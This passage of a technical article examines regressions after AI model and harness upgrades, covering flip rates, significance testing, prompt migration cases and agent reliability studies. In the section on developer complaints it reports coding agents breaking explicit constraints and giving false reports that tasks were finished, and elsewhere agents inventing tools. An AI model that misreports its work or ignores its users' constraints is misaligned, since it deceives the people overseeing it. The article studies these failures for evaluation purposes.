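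On the same measure, the move to GPT-5 mini turned 11.5% of the EXAM grades from right to wrong, although total accuracy rose. With UMBRELA, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but 5.7% of grades still went from right to wrong. The lowest rate that Yu and colleagues highlight, 2.3%, came from a small update, Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Those were two of four releases in a series that Google brought out within three and a half months.

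A developer who rechecks only the cases where the old version had low confidence may miss some of the lost ones. Sheng and Lu tested how well confidence predicts losses on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how often the old model had lower confidence on a lost case than on one the new model still got right. Guessing would give 50%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the figure was between 74% and 84%, depending on the update. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was between 44% and 64%. Each update lost only 10 to 17 HumanEval problems, so those figures are rough, but the old model's confidence looks like a poor guide to which programs will break.

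### Telling a change from chance

A developer who sees 900 correct cases become 930 may wonder whether the new version is really better. McNemar's test answers this using only the cases whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

```
(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (70 − 40)² / 110 = 8.2
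```

A value at least this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004), so the improvement is probably real. With a tenth as many cases, the same proportions give 7 gains and 4 losses. An exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers, then gives p = 0.55, so the developer has learned almost nothing about whether the improvement is real.

An upgrade can pass McNemar's test and still break cases that used to work, because the test only checks whether the total number of correct cases changed. If an upgrade fixes 70 cases and breaks 70 others, the test statistic is zero, the best possible score for "no difference".

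The test also treats each result as fixed, but a model can answer the same request differently on different runs. Suppose that the old version always passes 820 of the 1,000 cases, never passes 20, and passes each of the other 160 half the time. It will score about 900. If the developer runs this same version a second time, a quarter of the 160 uncertain cases will pass first and then fail:

```
160 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40
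```

All 40 losses in the earlier table could therefore appear without any upgrade. About 40 gains would appear as well, so McNemar's test would usually find no significant difference, but the negative flip rate would still count the losses as regressions.

Running the old version twice shows how many flips to expect from chance alone. To find out which cases have changed, the developer has to run each one several times on both versions and compare the pass rates. Even then, a drop from 10 passes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The developer also needs more cases, because repeating one request doesn't show how the new version handles others.

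Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token each time, reduces the variation between runs but does not always remove it. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times at this setting, and total accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, so noise can't explain the larger changes in their totals. But two runs with the same total can still differ on individual grades, so chance might account for some of the 2.3% lost in the smallest update.

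Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times with some randomness switched on. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer all 20 times. Most of the regressions were therefore probably lasting changes in behaviour, although 20 identical answers can't rule out a small chance of a different one.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Many failures after an upgrade come from a requirement that the prompt never stated and the old version happened to meet. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two releases of GPT-4 and found that far less of the newer one's code ran directly. Critics objected that the newer release had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the scoring did not remove before running it, so the score fell even when the code inside was correct. The scoring was an unfair measure of programming ability, but the failure was real for any application that fed the model's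 output straight to an interpreter. Its developer could fix the problem by removing the marks.

In a more recent case, a company had a system that let employees ask for reports in plain English. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* identifies the original account as a VentureBeat article, "When Claude changed, everything changed". According to The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports*, the company built the system on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and upgraded to 3.7 and 4.0 without trouble. By mid-2025 the system was producing several hundred reports a month.

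For each request the model returned three fields: a description, the API call to make, and the filters to send with it. For a report on sales in the Northeast from January to March, a correct answer might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Sales volume, Northeast, January to March 2026",
  "api_call": "POST /reports/sales",
  "post_body": {"region": "Northeast", "from": "2026-01", "to": "2026-03"}
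}
```

After the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes put the filters into the description and left `post_body` empty. The harness sent the empty field, as designed. Some services returned an error, but others returned sales for every region or for all time. Someone who had asked about the Northeast could receive national figures in a normal-looking report.

The new version also sometimes replied with a question about what the user wanted. This would be sensible in a chat, but the harness was designed on the assumption that every reply would lead to an API call, and it had no way to pass a question to the user.

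The prompt had described what each field was for without saying that the description field must be ordinary prose and must not repeat the other fields. Three earlier model versions had kept the fields separate anyway. The company went back to Sonnet 4.0, but between deploying 4.0 and 4.5 it had added connections to other services and tested them with 4.5. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* reports that the team had to retest them all with the old model, under time pressure.

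A strict schema could have forced the model to fill in the region and dates, but it could not have guaranteed the right values, and it would have prevented the model from asking a question instead. The harness could also have refused to run a report with an empty `post_body`, producing an error message instead of a misleading report. The summaries give the failure rate only as a "meaningful percentage" of requests, and no experiment confirms the team's explanation. Adding the missing rule to the prompt and rerunning the failed requests on Sonnet 4.5 would test that explanation directly.

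Many changes between versions are harder to spot than misplaced fields. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' reasoning for 11,787 lost grades in the Gemini Flash family. With UMBRELA, the most common explanation (31.3%) was that the newer model gave too much weight to one detail. With EXAM, it was that the newer model set too strict a threshold (33.3%), and in another 18.3% the final grade contradicted the model's own reasoning. Broken formatting explained 4.6% of the UMBRELA losses and none of the EXAM losses, so a format check would have missed nearly all of them. These percentages are rough because one of the models under study diagnosed the losses and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

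### Three models at Tursio

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe the same problem at their company, Tursio, which sells a search tool for business databases. The tool makes an average of 33 model calls to turn a question such as "analyse delinquency over the last three months" into a database query.

Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down in June 2025, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that this model too would go, with three months' notice, and Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1. The same prompts gave these results on the company's regression tests:

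| Model | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% |

The first figure is partly a product of the method, because Tursio had adjusted its prompts until they passed these tests on GPT-4-32k. Any other model, even a better one, could only match that score or fall below it. The table is good evidence that the prompts did not carry over perfectly, but it doesn't reliably show which model is best.

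Both newer models invented column names, missed instructions to sort or group the results, and misread a column called `TIMES_LATE` as a reference to time. GPT-4.1 also left out the sorting that a phrase like "over time" implies. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes used the wrong output format or added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not parse.

If a system makes 33 calls per question and each call has an independent 2% chance of breaking, about half of all questions will contain at least one broken call (1 − 0.98^33 = 0.49). If the 2% failure rate instead comes from tests that each cover a whole question, it means that 2% of users' questions will fail.

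### Rewriting the prompt

Tursio's developers fixed the prompts using OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warns that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". In simplified form, the old prompt for finding a query's filters was three short sentences followed by examples. It asked the model to find the filters, join the words of a column name with underscores and leave the names unquoted.

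The new prompt gives the exact output format and adds rules that GPT-4-32k had followed without being told. The model must infer columns that the question only implies, keep the wording of values close to the question's, and return `filters: []` if there are no filters. With prompts rewritten this way, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

This shows that the failures could be repaired, but passing the tests that guided the repair is weaker evidence than passing new ones. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that regression tests protect only the current workload, and they wrote 110 more questions for future migrations.

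The new prompt may also contain an accidental dependency. Two of its published examples ask for records between 2018 and 2009, and the sample answers keep the dates in that impossible order. GPT-4.1 passed the tests with these examples in the prompt. A later model might treat the order as a mistake and swap the dates, or follow the examples and leave real mistakes uncorrected.

Adding general advice to a prompt is riskier than stating a missing rule. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each kind of task. Stating the required output more strictly improved data extraction with both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's message, Qwen's score for answering from supplied documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

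Commey's experiment shows how a developer who repairs one task after an upgrade can break another that shares the prompt. It does not measure the effect of an upgrade itself, because Commey changed the prompts and kept the models fixed. The drop would be too large to be noise if the 30 cases were independent, but a program generated them from a smaller handwritten set, so many probably resemble one another.

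Model developers can also reduce negative flips in training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two common methods: distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one, and ensembling, in which several models produce the answer together. Customers who use a model through an API can't apply either method.

Developers can keep both versions and choose between them for each request, as long as the provider still offers the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this, using the old model for the 10% of cases that seemed most likely to have regressed. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model fixed some regressions but lost about as many of the new model's gains, or more. Their more complex methods for predicting regressions need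 the model's internal probabilities, so they work best with open-weight models.

### Do newer models need less tuning?

Many developers expect this problem to shrink because better models understand a request without elaborate wording, and some evidence supports them. The upgrade from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 that broke the reporting system helped the workplace search company Glean. Glean's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 optimizes tool execution to unlock 10% of queries* reports that its agent's average number of tool calls fell from 2.08 to 1.61 and its planning rounds from 3.08 to 2.19. The new version also ran several calls at once "without forceful prompting". But fewer calls help only if the answers stay right, and a count of newly answerable queries excludes those the agent used to answer correctly and now gets wrong.

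Every negative flip is an error by the new version, so a version that makes few errors can't have many negative flips. If the new version in the earlier example got 990 of the 1,000 cases right, it could have lost at most 10, or 1.1% of the 900 that used to work. The chance of a loss in a ten-step task would then be at most 11%, instead of 37%. However, developers tend to give better models longer tasks. At a loss rate of 1.1% per step, the chance of a loss in a 40-step task would be 36%.

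Greater ability also helps less with arbitrary conventions. A stronger model is more likely to get Judy's income right, because the problem has one answer that anyone can work out, but it cannot work out that a particular harness ignores everything in the description field. Whether it follows an unwritten rule like this depends on its default behavior, which a provider can change even while improving the model in every other respect. Shorter prompts leave more of these rules unwritten.

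A prompt can therefore become easier to write and still need checking at every upgrade. Claude Code's much shorter prompt for the newest models suggests that they need less instruction. But its developers probably wouldn't keep a different prompt for each model if one worked equally well for all of them. Prompts have clearly become quicker to fix, because shorter ones take less time to rewrite.

The evidence is thinnest for agents. Yu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Sheng and Lu all tested models without tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used tools, but they compared different models, not successive versions of one. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study that keeps several prompts and tool definitions fixed across successive versions of a tool-using agent. Such a study would need to test each of at least two wordings on each of at least two versions, and run each task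 several times. It would also have to record the tool calls as well as the final result, because an agent can stop making a correct call after an upgrade and still finish the task another way.

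## Which failures fade and which remain in newer models

Newer models usually complete more tasks than older ones, but some failures decline more slowly than others, and some become more common. Skipped tool calls were more common in the newer Qwen models that Soni tested, and attacks were more common in the later OpenAI models that UK AISI tested. Many published figures on the remaining failures are percentages of all failures, which are easy to misread.

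### Rates and shares

A category's rate is how often that failure happens per task. Its share is the part it makes up of all failures. The two are linked:

```
rate = total failure rate × share
```

Suppose an old and a new version each attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The figures are made up.

| Failure | Old version | Share | New version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 120 | 60% | 30 | 37.5% |
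| Ignored instruction | 50 | 25% | 30 | 37.5% |
| False report of success | 30 | 15% | 20 | 25% |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 80 | 100% |

Ignored instructions grew from 25% to 37.5% of failures, but the share of tasks that failed this way fell from 5% to 3%. This is because the overall failure rate fell by a factor of 2.5, while ignored instructions' share of failures grew by a factor of only 1.5.

### Broken imports and outdated interfaces

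*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) studies generated programs, not tool calls. The researchers asked 17 models to write programs for one of three versions of Qiskit, a software library for quantum computing. They ran each model's 450 programs in all three versions, for a total of 1,350 runs per model. The table compares the models with the most and fewest failures.

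| Error | Llama 4 Scout: runs | Share of failures | Claude Opus 4.7: runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken import | 901 | 72% | 60 | 12% |
| Outdated interface | 35 | 3% | 284 | 59% |
| All failures | 1,256 | 100% | 485 | 100% |

The rate of outdated-interface errors rose along with their share, from 3% to 21% of runs. This is partly because a program that stops at a broken import never reaches an outdated call further down. Among runs without an import error, the rate still rose from 8% to 22%, so import errors hiding outdated calls explain only part of the increase.

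The scoring may explain more, because it counts an outdated interface as a failure even when the program works with only a warning. Two thirds of the runs also used a different version from the one named in the prompt, so a program written correctly for an old version could fail in a newer one. The study is therefore better evidence that weak models write code that won't start than that strong models ignore the requested version.

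But some strong models seem to ignore it. Of the programs GPT-5.4 wrote for the middle version through Codex, 25% passed in that version and 69% passed in the newest. All 17 models did worst on the middle version.

*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found a similar contrast in programs for quantum chemistry and related problems. DeepSeek 3.2 failed mostly because it surrounded its code with explanations that the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5.2's code ran more often and failed mainly by timing out or by producing wrong numbers, which are harder to notice than a program that doesn't start.

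### What developers complain about

Coding agents edit files and run commands, so their failures involve tools. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. GPT-5.4 searched them for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded unsupported cases, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

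The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes and misreported its work in 23%. In one session, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was completely finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but the developer then hit an error about a missing database column.

From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per user message fell. Broken constraints and false reports became a larger share of all failures, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work became a smaller share. Broken constraints probably still became rarer per message, because the fall in total failures was large relative to the average rate. The fitted trend fell by about 0.12 failures per message over the 15 months, while the average was 0.132 in code editors and 0.051 in command-line agents.

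The difference between those two averages is a problem for the trend itself, because command-line sessions came mostly in the later months. If their portion of all messages had grown from 10% to 80%, the total rate would have fallen without any agent improving:

```
0.1 × 0.051 + 0.9 × 0.132 = 0.124
0.8 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 0.132 = 0.067
```

Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of shares separately for each setting. The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both. The share of false reports also rose in both, but not significantly, so the evidence for that change is much weaker.

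The study counts only failures that a developer objected to in the chat, so it misses small bugs that developers fix without comment. Developers are more likely to object when an agent ignores a direct request. Most sessions also lack a record of which model was running, and models, harnesses, users and tasks all changed over the period. The trends therefore can't show what any one model version changed.

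### Several failures in one run

A weaker model may also fail in more ways at once. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST's 14 failure modes to 310 runs on ITBench, where agents use logs, measurements and commands to diagnose faults in computer systems. In the table, recall is roughly the share of true causes the agent found.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run | Lost earlier conversation |
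|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Gemini's main remaining weakness was poor verification. It often found the right signals but finished without checks such as confirming that an alert had cleared. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require such evidence before letting the agent stop.

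The number of modes per run exaggerates the difference somewhat. An agent that loses its history may then wander off the task and repeat old steps, so one fault counts as three modes. Some modes are also harmless, since Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. The models come from three companies, so the table shows how weak and strong models differ but is only indirect evidence of what happens when one company updates its model.

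### The same task, five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing versions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026, keeping the tasks and harnesses fixed. The agents had tools for both sets of tasks: GAIA's 165 questions, which require web browsing, files and code, and the 26 customer service tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors.

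Each model attempted every task five times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the task's consistency score is:

```
(2p − 1)²

5 or 0 successes out of 5    1
4 or 1                       0.36
3 or 2                       0.04
```

The model's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs can have very different scores. If an agent always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth, it scores 1, and its developer can give the fifth task to a person. An agent that completes each task in 80% of its runs scores 0.36, and the developer can't predict which runs will fail.

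Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but this kind of consistency stayed low and improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Other aspects of reliability did improve. Recent models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer customer service rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled tool errors well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

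The consistency score rewards an agent for always failing. A model that goes from no successes in five attempts to three has improved, but its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. This probably explains some of the small models' good results, and flat consistency scores can hide real progress. Even so, a model that succeeds three times in five has only an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.6^5), so its owner still can't leave it to run unsupervised.

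### Reasoning training and invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that small open models that reason before acting invent more tools than those that don't. They wrote requests that each required a particular tool, covering 296 tools in total, and withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A judge model counted the responses that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

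The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks by reinforcement learning, with and without a required reasoning step before each call.

| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

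Training on school mathematics alone also raised the failure rates, so the model was not just copying tool habits from its training tasks. Telling the trained model to use only the tools provided barely helped, and its failure rate with no tools was still 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest answers helped more, with a failure rate of 55.8%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

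Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to reasoning, since the two training runs otherwise had the same data and settings. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more from the training, as its reward shows, so its failures could come from how much the training changed it. Comparing the two models at the same level of reward would help separate these explanations.

The effect is also less clear in models that companies have released. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, switching reasoning on raised its failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% (12 cases to 16), a difference that could easily be chance. When it had an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is too large a rise to be chance. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B failed much less often without tools than the older Qwen2.5-7B had before its extra training (5.4% against 34.8%), but the two were about level with an irrelevant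 tool.

Later work mostly narrows the finding. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that complete post-training can reduce invented content while partial training increases it, but calls the question unsettled. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ravikumar writes that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models, but reports no new measurements. He argues that the pressure to answer remains because popular benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer.

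Training seems to affect how much content models invent more than extra reasoning at the time of use does. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models without tool calls and found that GPT-5.5 invented content at a rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which also covers plain text, reasoning models invented more content than other models, but a larger reasoning budget did not make this worse.

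The most recent evidence on tools suggests that unfamiliar names are a bigger difficulty. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list that always contained a suitable tool, then replaced that tool with an equivalent one under another name. The table shows how often models chose a wrong or non-existent tool.

| Model | Original tool | Renamed equivalent |
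|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% |
| Four recent strong models | 3.9% to 8.6% | 19.6% to 31.4% |

The strong models did better in both columns, but a developer who tested only familiar tools would greatly underestimate their errors. Qi and colleagues also removed the tool list and asked models for a call ten times. On average, the most common tool name appeared in 61% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model. Errors rose most where one name dominated these answers and the real tool had a different name. This resembles Ronacher's explanation of the invented keys in Pi, that a model applies habits from its training to tools that work differently.

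Five published methods for reducing such errors all worked with the original tools but increased errors with the renamed ones. None reduced errors on average across the six variations of the tool list tested.

### Failures that users don't mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but not tool use. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 conversations, and it marked 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Typically, the user accepted a confident wrong answer, or ChatGPT misunderstood the question and gave a plausible answer to a different one.

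When 2,000 of the old prompts were rerun on two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible.

The fall is convincing because the prompts stayed the same, although Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with others. The second result means much less because each test ended after one reply, so users had no chance to object. Under those conditions, nearly any failure by any model would count as invisible.

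The more detailed labels show that the kinds of failure changed. Between the original replies and Sonnet 4.6's, the number that drifted off topic fell from 74 to none, while the number that gave more than the user wanted rose from 344 to 558 and the number with a malfunction rose from 30 to 69. Potts and Sudhof suggest that users now expect more of AI, but that can't explain a rise on prompts from 2023 and 2024.

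### Harder to see, or harder tasks?

These findings may mean that the remaining failures are harder to see. This is plausible because a crash or a failed test shows a developer or a training process exactly what to correct, while a false report of success does not. Successful runs can also hide errors. *StateMirror* (2026) found tool calls based on false assumptions in 32.3% of successful coding runs, compared with 46.6% of failed ones. As more runs succeed, fewer people will have a reason to look for such calls. But none of the studies cited here compares how often people notice failures in old and new versions.

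Alternatively, easy failures may have disappeared and users may now attempt harder tasks. This could explain some of the trends in coding sessions, where developers chose their own tasks, but not the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, because they gave every model the same tasks.

Both readings could be true, and telling them apart would require testing old and new models on both old and new tasks. Researchers could save a sample of tasks from a year ago, collect a fresh sample, and have users complete both sets with each model version. Independent checkers would inspect the final state of the files or records, so that the failure count didn't depend on complaints. The researchers would separately record whether the user or a monitor had noticed each failure.

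| Comparison | If failures are harder to see | If users attempt harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new version on the old tasks | Users notice a smaller part of the new version's failures | Users notice about the same part |
| Old version on the old and new tasks | About the same failure rate | More failures on the new tasks |

Harder to see doesn't have to mean more unnoticed failures. Suppose the old version fails on 20% of tasks and users notice half of the failures, while the new version fails on 8% and users notice a quarter:

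```
old version   0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = 10% of tasks fail unnoticed
new version   0.08 × (1 − 0.25) =  6%
```

The new version is safer per task, even though each of its failures is more likely to go unnoticed. It could cause more damage in total if users gave it larger tasks or stopped checking its work before important changes.

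## Finding the cause of a regression and testing before a switch

When an agent starts making more mistakes, its users usually blame the model, because the model writes the text they read. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that users of coding agents do this even when the decline follows a harness update. A changed server setting or tool can cause a similar decline. A developer who blames the wrong part may rewrite prompts or pay for another model without fixing the fault.

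### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The API was unaffected.

| In force | Change | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort went from high to medium | Claude seemed less intelligent |
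| 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited the length of the model's text | Worse code |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort seemed to reduce quality only slightly. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog and later displayed the setting more prominently, but most users never changed it. Anthropic restored the high default after customers said they would rather wait.

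A bug caused Claude Code to delete the reasoning. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of a conversation's input, which makes the next request cheaper. The copy expires when a session sits idle, so a user who returns after an hour pays full price for the next request. Claude Code was supposed to lower that cost by dropping old reasoning from that one request, but it dropped reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Each deletion also changed the input, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

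Anthropic added the length limits because Opus 4.7 writes more than Opus 4.6. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one of these showed a 3% drop for both models.

A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means 3 percentage points, say from 80% to 77%, the usual formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection gives:

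```
n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 runs of each prompt
```

Running the same tasks with both prompts reduces this number, but a few hundred runs would still probably miss the drop.

The caching bug had a large effect, but only on some sessions. It passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Many Anthropic staff used internal builds instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the people trying to reproduce it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

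The complaints were harder to interpret because users could have different problems on different dates. On 1 April a user could have had both lower effort and missing reasoning, while on 12 April a user with an up-to-date copy had none of the three problems. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching the problem first. The audit is good evidence that the behaviour changed, but a different model, a lower effort level or missing reasoning could each have caused the change.

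A developer can quickly narrow down the cause of a regression by sending an input saved before the decline straight to the API, with the same settings. If the answers are as good as they used to be, the model and its servers are probably fine, and the developer can next check how the harness now builds the input.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public build. It also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, this time with all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.7 found the caching bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

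### Bugs and releases

Claude Code's troubles fit a broader pattern. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 bugs from closed reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Problems with APIs and other connected services caused 21.4% of the bugs, wrong configuration caused 15.9%, and model behaviour caused 10.0%. The model behaviour group includes 80 bugs in which the tool misjudged which models or features the user could use, and these seem more like harness faults.

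The 10% figure probably underestimates how often the model is at fault in daily use. Zhang and colleagues counted wrong answers as bugs only when they recurred across similar prompts. They also studied only closed reports, which over-represent faults that developers can fix in code, as they do in Shah and colleagues' sample.

Harnesses also change much faster than models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source coding agents up to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands 1.5, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Many coding agents install updates automatically, so the harness can change and the user notice only that the agent behaves differently.

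To measure the effect of these updates, the researchers kept one model fixed (Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server) and ran it in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. They tested each release twice on the same 50 programming problems. The share of problems solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend.

The researchers take the close agreement between the two runs as ruling out chance, but chance still explains part of that range. The two runs of a problem disagreed 12.3% of the time. If p is the chance of solving a problem, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which gives:

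```
average p(1 − p)                      = 0.123 / 2        = 0.0615
standard error of one release's score = √(0.0615 / 100)  = 2.5 points
```

If all 35 releases were equally good, chance would typically put about 10 points between the best and worst scores. The actual gap was 16, so some releases probably differed, but a 5-point gap between two neighbouring releases is weak evidence that one is better.

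Token use changed more clearly. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per problem and the latest about 668,000. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the score stayed at 26%. That update rewrote the search tools and the way the harness presents tool results to the model. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than the version before it, though it also solved more problems (33%, up from 26%). Both updates passed all the project's automated checks. Qwen Code has more than 300 tests, but none measures how many problems the agent solves or how many tokens it uses.

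Keeping the model fixed isolates the effect of the harness, but only for that model. Later releases of Qwen Code might have done better with a newer model.

### Two models in two harnesses

Opus 4.7 and the length limits in the prompt reached Claude Code on the same day, so a difference between that week's sessions and the previous week's could have come from either change or both. To separate the effects, a developer can run the same tasks with every combination of old and new model and old and new prompt. The success rates here are made up.

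| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| New model | 84% | 95% | +11 points |
| Effect of the new model | −6 points | +7 points | |

The new model lowers the success rate in the old harness and raises it in the new one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

```
7 − (−6) = 13 points
```

The harness column gives the same number, 11 − (−2) = 13.

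Trying one change at a time would mislead a developer. The new model alone gives 84% and the new harness alone gives 88%, so each change looks worth reversing, and the developer might never try both together, which gives 95%.

The model's share of the 5-point improvement also depends on the order of the changes. If the developer changes the model first, the score falls by 6 points, then rises by 11 when the harness changes. If the developer changes the harness first, the score falls by 2 points, then rises by 7 when the model changes. Averaging the two orders credits the model with 0.5 points and the harness with 4.5, but this split is only a convention.

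These differences need a lot of runs. With 100 independent tasks in each combination:

```
0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.3775

standard error = √(0.3775 / 100) = 6.1 points
95% interval   = 13 ± 12, or about 1 to 25 points
```

The interval barely excludes zero. The model's separate effects, −6 and +7, have margins of error of about 9 and 8 points, so either could be due to chance. Four times as many tasks would halve the margins. Using the same tasks in all four combinations usually narrows them too, because the tasks are then equally hard in each.

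Even a precise result doesn't show which part of the new harness suits the new model. To find out, the developer has to undo the harness changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since the old and new versions of the model, prompt, tools and effort level make 16 combinations.

All four combinations should also run in the same week. If the old model in the old harness no longer scores about 90%, something else has changed, such as the accounts service or the provider's servers, and last month's figures are no use for comparison.

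Public leaderboards rarely allow this kind of analysis. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and found that 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses crossed, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The pairing's share is too large to be chance, but it also includes differences between runs labelled with the same model and harness. These shares are rough estimates, and the harness's could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

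In a harness from the software company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result (53%), but GPT-4o had one of its worst (26%, against 38% to 39% in two other harnesses). Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two harnesses, and the better model changed in only two of them, both with small gaps. But the leaderboard covers three years of models, which differ enormously. Consecutive versions differ less, so the harness and its pairing with the model could matter relatively more.

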